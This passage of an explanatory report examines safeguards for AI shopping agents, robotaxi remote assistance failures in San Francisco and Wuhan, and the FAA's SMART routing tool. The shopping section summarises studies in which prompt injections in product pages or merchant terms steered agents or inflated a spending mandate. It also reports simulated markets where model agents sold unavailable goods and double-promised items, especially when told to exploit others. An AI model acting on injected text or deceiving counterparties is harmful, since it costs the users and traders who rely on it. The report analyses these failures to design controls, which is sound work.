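Suppose a customer asks an agent for "running shoes under £120 by Friday" and then goes to work. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of running shoes in the customer's size, for no more than £120 including delivery, from any of three named shops. The customer reads these limits on the trusted surface and approves them. The agent finds a pair for £104 with £5 delivery, and the shop signs a checkout for £109. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The credential provider confirms that £109 is within the limit and that the shop is on the list, then releases a payment credential for that checkout. The shop confirms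 that the basket is the one it offered and meets the limits on the goods. The processor then collects £109, and the receipts go out.

Even for this successful purchase, someone had to turn the request into terms that software can test. The customer did not say whether £120 included delivery. "By Friday" is even harder to test, because a mandate that expires on Friday stops the agent from buying later but not from accepting delivery on Monday. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, but each needs a defined format and a method of evaluating it. Until someone supplies these for delivery dates, the agent can be told to meet the Friday deadline, but the mandate cannot enforce it.

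One of the shops' pages might contain a prompt injection promoting a particular pair. If the agent reads it after the customer has signed, the mandate limits the damage. The credential provider should reject an attempt to charge £180 or to pay a shop that is not on the list. But the agent could still choose a worse pair at £118, and the signatures would be valid and the purchase within every limit.

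Prompt injection can do more damage before the customer signs, because it can change the limits the customer is asked to approve. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrated this with a customer who wanted a camera for at most $50. Misleading terms from the merchant led the agent to draft a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on who would receive the money. The customer approved it because the extra amount looked like a normal allowance for checkout costs. The merchant could then use the valid mandate to charge $80 for the same camera.

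An agent can make a bad purchase without being attacked. It might buy a £119 pair of shoes designed for muddy trails when the customer runs on roads, or a pair the customer already owns. In a real market for second-hand goods that Anthropic ran among its staff, an agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already had. In such a case, the mandates would prove that the agent had authority to spend the money, but no signature could prove that it chose well.

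If the customer stayed to approve the exact basket, they might notice the wrong shoes. Prior approval of this kind works well for a single purchase, but automation bias would make it less reliable for a household's hundredth purchase of the month.

### What tests of shopping agents have found

Several research groups have tested how easily shop content can steer an agent. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark that runs in a sandboxed online shop, covers injections in product descriptions, customer reviews, ratings and data supplied by sellers.

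In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested version 0.1 of AP2. They built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, ten times with ordinary product descriptions and ten times with an instruction injected into one of them. The agent never ranked an unexpected or irrelevant product first in the ordinary runs, but it ranked the product with the injected instruction first in all ten of the others. In six of those ten, the choice clearly contradicted what the user wanted. They also posed as a malicious user and tried to make the system disclose someone else's stored details, and succeeded in two of ten attempts.

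These were small tests of one model and one shopping task. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and two out of ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. Debi and colleagues measured which product the agent ranked first, not what the customer bought. The customer still had to approve the cart and might have rejected the shoes. The result is strong evidence that a valid mandate does not protect the choice that comes before it, but it does little to show how often shoppers would lose money.

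Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol, and used five demonstrations to show that all eight were feasible. To score each threat, they averaged a conventional severity rating with a rating of how much the agent's features, such as its autonomy, increased the danger. They then multiplied the average by 0.97 because they had demonstrated the attacks but not observed them in real use. Misleading an agent before the customer signs scored (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97, or about 7.2 out of 10, just above the threshold of 7. They ran the tests on a system they had built, because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. The tests do not measure how often such attacks occur in practice.

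Agents also make mistakes on ordinary shopping sites. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested agents on shop pages that added items to the basket or changed the price before checkout. Even with a prompt meant to reduce these errors, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a violation rate of 27% for added items and 90% for price changes. GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well but consistently missed price changes. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In *AgentLAB* (2026), sales messages planted in search results and product pages led an agent to choose a $49.99 shirt after it had seen one for $13.71, although its instructions had not changed. Without the planted messages, agents chose products priced close to the cheapest option.

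A spending cap would stop only some of these failures. If the price of the running shoes rose from £104 to £124 before checkout, the £120 limit would block the payment. If it rose to £114, the total with delivery would be £119 and the payment would go through, unless the customer had approved only the exact original price.

### What happens when agents trade with each other

Agents can also mistreat each other's users without any prompt injection. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated three second-hand markets, each built on a different model. In each market, 100 agents bought and sold for 30 simulated days. They then made copies of each market, handed 20 of the agents in each copy to one of five test models, and ran the copy for another seven simulated days. The 20 agents were given ordinary instructions, deadlines and sales targets, or instructions to exploit other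 traders. Testing every combination of market, model and instructions took 45 runs.

All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions. With deadlines, agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more of these double promises. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. With instructions to exploit others, this share rose to 33.4% overall and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had.

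Some of this reflects the design of the simulated market, which did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so agents had to keep track of their own promises. A real platform could prevent double promises by locking the item after the first acceptance. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between models are hard to interpret. But the rise from 15.4% to 33.4% suggests that a user who wants an agent to cheat can often get one that will.

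In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded real goods for them, with a budget of $100 per employee, without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs that did not lead to real exchanges, Anthropic gave some participants a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are considerable because the median price was only $12.

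The participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in a comparable one, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. The participants were volunteers trading among colleagues, so strangers might have been more suspicious. Still, the finding matters for disputes, because nobody examines the mandates until someone complains, and customers who do not know that their agent overpaid will not complain.

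Most documented losses in real use involve cryptocurrency. Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute cites reports that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These reports are evidence that such thefts happen, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Wallets are an obvious target because an agent that holds the key can complete a transfer without a bank or card network checking it.

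### Controls that do not depend on the agent

A customer's approval protects them best when it applies to an exact amount and payee. If the customer approves "£109 to this shop for this basket", any change to the amount or the recipient should invalidate the approval. EU and UK payment law already requires this for many online payments through a rule called dynamic linking, which makes the code that confirms a payment specific to its amount and payee. The screen also has to be trustworthy. After the camera demonstration, Aviv and colleagues recommended that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and state plainly when a mandate does not restrict the payee. They also recommended that it reject any maximum above the customer's own limit, whatever explanation the shop offers.

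For purchases that the customer will not see in advance, a cap at the bank is the more useful control. An agent with the password to an account containing £4,000 could spend all of it. If the customer instead gives it a separate account containing £150, it can lose no more than £150, provided the account has no overdraft and is not topped up automatically. An automatic daily top-up to £150 would raise the possible loss to £4,500 over 30 days. The DEV Community post, summarising a report in American Banker, describes a product of this kind from the broker Robinhood, with separate funds for the agent, hard spending limits and a one-tap kill switch.

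Someone also has to check the total spent against the mandate's limit. If an agent presents the same £120 mandate to two shops at once, each may see a valid authorisation, and the customer could pay £240. Under AP2, an agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 is designed on the assumption that the agent may misbehave. The credential provider or bank is better placed to enforce the limit because every payment passes through it. A similar gap appears in trading when an agent has accounts with several brokers.

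Accountants have long dealt with dishonest or careless staff through separation of duties, which means that the person who requests a payment cannot approve it or carry it out. With AI agents, the agent would request the payment, a person or a program with fixed rules would approve it, and the bank would execute it. American Banker's experts note that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money. A company could let its agent prepare supplier payments, have fixed rules approve those under £500 to known suppliers, and send the rest to a member of staff for approval. Its bank would refuse any payment that had not been approved in one of these ways.

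Separating roles is only useful if they can fail independently. AP2 lets one company perform several or all of its five roles. If the agent's provider also runs the approval screen and the wallet, a single fault or intrusion could affect all three. A second language model is a weak approver for much the same reason. In the camera demonstration, another agent was supposed to compare the mandate with the customer's request, but a prompt change had made it more lenient, and it accepted the merchant's explanation. Debi and colleagues likewise argue that checks on sensitive steps should run outside the model's reasoning.

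These controls take time, and customers will not want to approve every bus ticket. A low cap suits small purchases that the customer can return. Large or irreversible payments justify asking a person to approve the exact amount and recipient. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, goes further, arguing that a human should stay involved whenever money leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK.

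### Who bears the loss

Payment law in the US, the EU and the UK protects customers from payments they did not authorise, but does much less for people who authorised a payment and regret it. When an agent makes the payment, it can be hard to tell whether the customer authorised it.

Under Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who reports a lost or stolen card or access code within two business days generally loses no more than $50. This protection does not cover transfers by someone to whom the customer gave the card or code, unless the customer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The regulation's official commentary applies this exception even when the person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority given. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* says customers who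 share a password with an agent are highly unlikely to get their money back, and the commentary supports that view. Bank of America tells customers that they are responsible for activity that results from sharing their credentials, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514*.

The American rules do not clearly cover AI agents, because they concern transfers initiated by a person, and an AI agent is not a person in law. A court could regard the agent as the customer's tool, or the company running it as the person who received the password, and the customer would probably bear the loss either way. Prompt injection is a harder case, because a stranger who never received the password caused the payment. The commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access through fraud, and a customer could argue that planting text for an agent is much the same.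 The bank could answer that the customer gave the agent access. According to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are updating their terms to clarify liability. However, a bank's terms cannot remove rights that the Act gives customers.

Under EU and UK rules, if the customer did not consent to a payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank can make the customer bear at most £35 of the loss in the UK, or €50 in the EU, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting their login details. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record of a correct login is not necessarily enough. A customer whose agent used a shared password to make an unrequested transfer therefore has a better argument than in the US. The bank would probably reply that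 sharing the password was gross negligence, which would make the customer liable for the whole loss. It is unclear how courts would decide this, particularly if AI agents become common and banks know that their customers use them.

The running shoes case is different because the customer signed a mandate for up to £120. If an injected instruction led the agent to buy a poor £118 pair, the payment was probably authorised. EU and UK law offers a refund for some card payments and direct debits where the customer agreed to pay without knowing the exact amount, but only if the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A customer who set a £120 limit would find that difficult to argue about a £118 charge. Consumer law would help more, since people who buy goods online in the UK or the EU can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery. They may have to pay for the return, and the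 right is of little use against a seller who has disappeared.

UK banks must also reimburse many customers tricked into making a bank transfer. Callsign, a company that sells fraud controls, says in its blog post *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* that the limit is £85,000 per claim and that the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. It puts losses from this kind of fraud at £576.4 million in 2025. The rules assume that the fraudster deceived the customer. If the fraudster deceived only the agent, the customer may not have known about the payment. The payment could then count as unauthorised, as reimbursable fraud or, if a mandate covered it, as neither.

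Mandates are more helpful for dividing losses among companies. If a credential provider released £180 when the mandate allowed only £120, the documents would show that it had failed to enforce the limit. If the shop sent different shoes from those in its signed checkout, the customer could prove what it had promised. If every check passes but the shoes are a bad choice, no company has broken the protocol. AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others, so the customer's chance of a refund will depend on consumer law, the card network's rules and whatever the agent's provider has promised.

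## Robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan: too many requests for too few people

A payment can wait for approval without getting in anyone's way, but a waiting car takes up road space. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many driverless taxis waiting at once, because there were too few remote workers to answer their requests. The taxis belonged to Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the US and a sister company of Google. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped at once in Wuhan, some of them on expressways. So many stopped together that they probably had a fault in common.

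### How a Waymo car gets help

Waymo's onboard software does all the steering, braking and accelerating. When it encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote assistance worker. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. Waymo gave more detail in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who published it with replies from Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, and several others. The worker may only have to check whether the car is clean, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can accept or reject the worker's answer. The worker then returns to a shared pool to take the next request from any car in the fleet.

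Nobody watches the cars continuously, so remote assistance is closer to prior approval than to supervision, except that the software determines when approval is requested. A remote worker can therefore help only with problems that the software has detected.

About 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one worker for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo must employ more than 70 in total, because 70 is only the number on shift, though some coverage reports it as the total. The figure dates from two months after the blackout, and Waymo may have had a different number working that night.

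One worker for 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that its workers answer requests in seconds on average, and that the software resolves most of its questions itself before an answer arrives. The company sets staffing from forecasts for each city and time of day. It does not publish the number of requests, which it considers a trade secret, so outsiders cannot check how much spare capacity it normally has. The other six companies that Markey asked also refused to say how often their remote workers help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

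### The blackout of 20 December 2025

The power cut followed a fire at an electricity substation and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes it asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but the confirmation requests came in faster than the workers could answer them.

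Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's robotaxi services, make it possible to reconstruct the day. One is from Waymo (2026). The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also gives the views of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
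| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
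| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car that is blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The backlog is only part of the explanation. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, yet firefighters had to move a Waymo car more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

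Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge began, but cars already on the road still had to park or drive back to a depot through the same congestion. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That rule is sensible when one car has a problem, but when hundreds do, stopping the fleet takes longer because cars with passengers keep driving towards more dark traffic signals.

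SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low, since city staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

There had been a warning six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. In December the mayor again had to contact the company directly.

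### What the figures count

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. A total of 829 cars entered the area, so there were nearly two stoppages per car on average. Several accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

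Not all the stoppages happened at dark signals. Waymo attributed some to congestion or other people's erratic driving. Dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 crossings would therefore not give the share of dark signals at which a car got stuck.

In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, up to 64, someone had to come and move the car. Waymo's spokesperson gave KQED figures that add up to the same total, saying that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two more. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. The city disputes the count of two, because its records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

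Fast Company later investigated the burden that Waymo places on public services. Futurism's *Beta Tested*, which summarises the investigation, repeats the figure of nearly 1,600 stoppages and says that 31 calls from the emergency management department went unanswered. The department's director gave the same number of calls at the March hearing, but "unanswered" goes further than the city's records. According to the filing, dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, including one call of 53 minutes. The average was about five minutes, which is a long time for a dispatcher to be unavailable during a blackout. The city received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with the usual 2,785, although most were unrelated to driverless cars.

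SFCTA notes that Waymo declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. That would be the most useful figure, because the total number of stoppages counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one and so gives little idea of how much disruption the cars caused. The city has asked the commission to make the time, place and length of stoppages public, which would let the city plan around the streets where they do the most harm.

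### A queue at 200 requests a minute

Suppose that 70 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 140 requests a minute. If the cars send 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about four minutes and 17 seconds (600 ÷ 140 minutes). Apart from the 70 workers, these numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published the real ones. The table changes one assumption at a time.

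| Assumption | Requests cleared per minute | Queue after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 140 | 600 | 4 min 17 s |
| 20 extra workers | 180 | 200 | 1 min 7 s |
| 30 extra workers | 200 | 0 | None |
| Each answer takes 45 seconds, because the scenes are harder to judge | 93 | 1,067 | 11 min 26 s |
| The software sends half as many requests | 140 | 0 | None |

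Once the workers are at full capacity, small changes greatly affect the wait. Fifteen more seconds per answer nearly triples it. The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fell back to 100 a minute after ten minutes, the workers could clear only 40 of the waiting requests each minute and would need another 15 minutes to catch up.

The queue could not grow forever, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. If 829 cars each had one request in the queue, the last would wait about six minutes at this pace. Longer waits would require slower answers, requests from other cities or a badly managed queue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written at first without Waymo's explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could cause far longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. He also pointed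 out that some robotaxis were blocking others. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer. To clear such a jam, somebody has to see the whole street and free the cars in the right order.

### Why one shared cause defeats staffing for an average day

Forecasts of demand work well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van on one street and roadworks on another. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends a request every half hour on average, or 100 a minute across the fleet. Because the reasons are independent, quiet cars offset busy ones, and the total rarely goes above 130 a minute. Seventy workers who can together handle 140 a minute would almost never fall behind.

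Now suppose that a blackout makes 400 of those cars send a request every three and a half minutes. Even if the other 2,600 send no more than usual, the total doubles to about 200 requests a minute. The average over a year would hardly change, so a company that looked only at averages would see no reason to hire more people. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase the supply of remote workers to match. That may be true for predictable peaks such as an evening rush or a football match, but on 20 December the increase came too late or was too small.

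This is a common-mode failure, although no part of any car was broken. All the cars ran the same cautious rule, and one event triggered it in hundreds of them. Human drivers also slowed down and got confused that evening, but each could decide what to do without waiting for one of 70 people.

The same event also weakened the resources meant to deal with the stranded cars. Waymo's depots lost power, and congestion slowed the crews who had to fetch cars by road. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual, so its crews had less time to move taxis. Planners who treat these problems as independent will underestimate how often they happen together.

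### Fewer requests or more people

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer confirmation checks. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can react sooner. At the hearing, its representatives said the company had also improved staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added.

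In the invented example, halving the requests immediately removes the queue for every car in the region without any new workers, but it also removes a human check. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of what it calls an abundance of caution, and now considers them unsuited to a fleet of its present size. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the software usually handles dark signals well. But nobody outside the company knows how often remote workers answered "no" that evening, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the checks were. Waymo loses little by dropping them if workers almost always confirmed what the software proposed, but if they stopped one crossing in 50, the company should find another way to prevent those crossings.

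Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, argued in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure backup is available in a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman favour extra permit requirements once a fleet grows beyond a certain size. San Francisco's agencies want driverless car companies to write emergency plans, consult the city about them and test them in exercises, with stricter requirements for larger fleets.

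Reserve workers cost money even on the many days when nobody needs them, and they help only if they can start within minutes. But they would be useful in emergencies that Waymo's blackout setting does not cover, such as a flood or an earthquake. Reducing the number of requests is therefore the better remedy for a problem the company has already seen, while reserve workers are better for a new one.

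A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote workers are and will make fewer cars available when they have too much to do. This links the size of the active fleet to the number of people who can help it, somewhat like an exposure cap in trading. Reducing the fleet would have been reasonable in San Francisco at 5 p.m., but it would not have helped the cars already stuck.

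A California law that Waymo had to comply with by 1 July 2026 requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That deals with the 53 minutes on hold, but Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, said at the hearing that remote workers sometimes cannot move the car. The city also wants its "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, and Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing. On 14 August 2026, the CPUC (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan from Waymo, a new vehicle, and a larger service area in Northern and Southern California. More cars over a wider area will need more help in the next emergency, unless Waymo reduces the requests per car at least as fast as it adds cars.

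### A wrong answer about a school bus

Even when there are enough remote workers, they can give the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop on a road like this one. The car stopped, ahead of any other vehicle, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

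This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The board has not yet determined the probable cause and is investigating similar incidents in Austin. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars, while the federal road safety regulator was examining similar cases.

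People who check machines tend to trust them too much (automation bias, covered in the next section), but here the software had chosen the safe action and a person's advice led it to do otherwise. Every company that replied to Markey said its software would reject dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The criticism is fair, but software can reject some dangerous advice, such as a suggested path with a cyclist in the way, because its sensors detect the cyclist. Rejecting an answer is much harder when the software requested help because its own reading was uncertain.

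Markey's office also asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems the most likely explanation. The worker was in Michigan, and the staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its American centres at 150 milliseconds, but the bus was stopped with its lights flashing for several seconds. Perhaps the worker misread the picture, or the picture did not show the lights clearly. The board's final report should settle this.

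Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring two workers to agree before a car passes any school bus, while letting a single answer keep it waiting. Waiting needlessly loses a minute, but a car that passes a bus with active signals may hit a child. If each worker missed active signals once in 1,000 cases, two who judged independently would both miss them once in a million. In practice they would not be fully independent, since both would see the same unclear picture. The second check would also add to the queue on a busy day.

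### One hundred cars in Wuhan

In Wuhan, at least 100 cars stopped at once, without a queue building up over an hour as it had in San Francisco. Separate breakdowns can't plausibly explain this. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in a given hour, there would be one breakdown an hour on average, and 100 in the same hour would essentially never happen. The cars must have depended on something that failed for all of them.

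The timing alone does not show what that was. The cars might have lost their connection to the company, or a central server they rely on might have failed. A faulty software or map update could also have stopped them, as could a safety check that reacted to the same bad data in every car. These causes would leave different traces. A mobile network failure should have affected other users in the area, and a bad update should have stopped only the cars that had installed it. A failed server might have stopped Apollo Go cars in other cities as well.

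Each possible explanation calls for a different repair. A second mobile network would protect against a lost connection, and releasing updates to a few cars at a time would limit the damage from a bad one. If the cars stopped because a server failed, they need enough software on board to finish a journey, or at least park, without the server. Hiring more remote workers would do little in any of these cases. A worker cannot help a car that has lost its connection, and a team large enough for ordinary requests would still be too small if 100 cars needed help in the same minute.

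Smith raised the same concern about San Francisco. If the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote assistance. An earthquake could well knock out both, and Koopman thinks regulators should now require companies to prove they can handle one.

### When stopping is not a safe fallback

A booking agent can usually stop safely at any point, but whether a car can stop safely depends on where it is. A car stopped at a kerb harms nobody. In a junction it can block an ambulance, and on an expressway another vehicle may hit it.

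The distance a driver needs to stop behind a stationary car rises steeply with speed. Suppose the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, slowing by six metres per second every second. Stopping takes about 18 metres from 30 km/h and about 75 metres from 80 km/h, or more on a wet road. Passengers in a stationary car on an expressway have no good option, since staying inside exposes them to a collision and getting out exposes them to traffic. Waymo advises riders to stay seated with their belts fastened but leaves the decision to them.

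A minimal risk condition is the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its journey. Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. The standard sorts automated driving into levels. At level 4, the car must reach a safe state without relying on a person to take over, while at level 3 a person has to be ready to step in. Smith argues that level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Waymo describes its system as level 4, but by Smith's test the cars that waited at dark junctions on 20 December did not meet that description at the time.

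A better fallback is to keep driving until the car finds somewhere suitable to stop. Aurora says that if no remote worker responds, its trucks perform a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. In San Francisco, however, the cars were still connected, so they kept waiting for an answer. A time limit would address this. After 60 seconds without an answer, for instance, a car could treat the request as refused and look for a kerb on its own side of the junction, though a car at the front of a queue may have no kerb within reach. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained worker move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

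Each stopped car does more harm when others have stopped nearby. Traffic can usually get around one stationary car, but two side by side can block a street. Most of the harm ends when the cars move again, but a delay to an ambulance may have irreversible consequences.

A stop mechanism for a fleet should therefore not work like the one in trading, where a single decision cancels every order at once. Halting all the cars with one command would produce something very like what happened in Wuhan. On 20 December, Waymo told its cars to park and then returned them to the depots in waves. This was the right kind of instruction, but Waymo gave it too late. Such an instruction works only if each car can carry it out without further help. Regulators could test that before approving a larger fleet by having the company disconnect a sample of cars on a closed course and counting how many reach a safe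 place to stop.

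## The FAA's airspace tool: the machine proposes, a person decides

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, has a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). It proposes routes and departure times for flights, and people decide whether to use them. They usually have longer to think than Waymo's remote workers, who had to answer while a car waited in the road. SMART is not an AI agent in the sense used here, because it changes nothing by itself. This makes it a favourable case for prior approval, and if human review fails even here, it is unlikely to work for agents that act every few seconds.

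### What SMART reads and proposes

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already made route-planning software for airlines, supplies it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. The contract also covers a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic flow system, and SMART is an addition to that replacement, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

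SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. It uses them to predict, hours to weeks ahead, where traffic will exceed what the airspace or an airport can handle. It then suggests changes to ease the bottleneck. In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis (2026) describes the software as predictive machine learning, not the generative AI behind chatbots.

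The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes a cargo plane heading from Tampa to Dallas Fort Worth when more flights were due to land than the airport could take. SMART proposed a shorter route further south, air traffic controllers accepted it, and the plane arrived 12 minutes early. The example comes from the Department of Transportation, which did not give the date or the operator.

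The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short fact sheet, calls the tool a planning layer and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. At high altitude, that normally means at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft 80 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at 480 knots each would meet in five minutes, so a controller has to act well before then, while someone planning around tomorrow's thunderstorm has hours.

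In practice the two jobs overlap. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April that up to two hours before a conflict, a controller would get a notice suggesting a small change to a flight path (Travel Tomorrow, 2026). A poor proposal could send too many aircraft into one controller's sector and make it harder to keep them apart. It would not normally put two aircraft on a collision course, because controllers would still separate them.

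### Who reviews a proposal

FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and forward recommendations to the agency's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The Command Center passes them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to adopt them. Airlines then receive the new routes and can also decline them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

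Accounts differ on who decides at the local facility. AVweb refers to local management, while the Atlanta paper and the department's story about the Tampa flight refer to controllers. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, says the tool is for traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across a region and do not keep individual aircraft apart. The difference affects training and workload, since a traffic manager can study a proposal for several minutes but a controller handling a dozen aircraft cannot.

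Having several reviewers also protects less than it seems to if each relies on the others. The local facility's review, like the suggested second check on school buses, adds much only if it is independent. It will not be independent if staff there assume that Washington has already found any errors.

### From three airports to the whole country in 50 days

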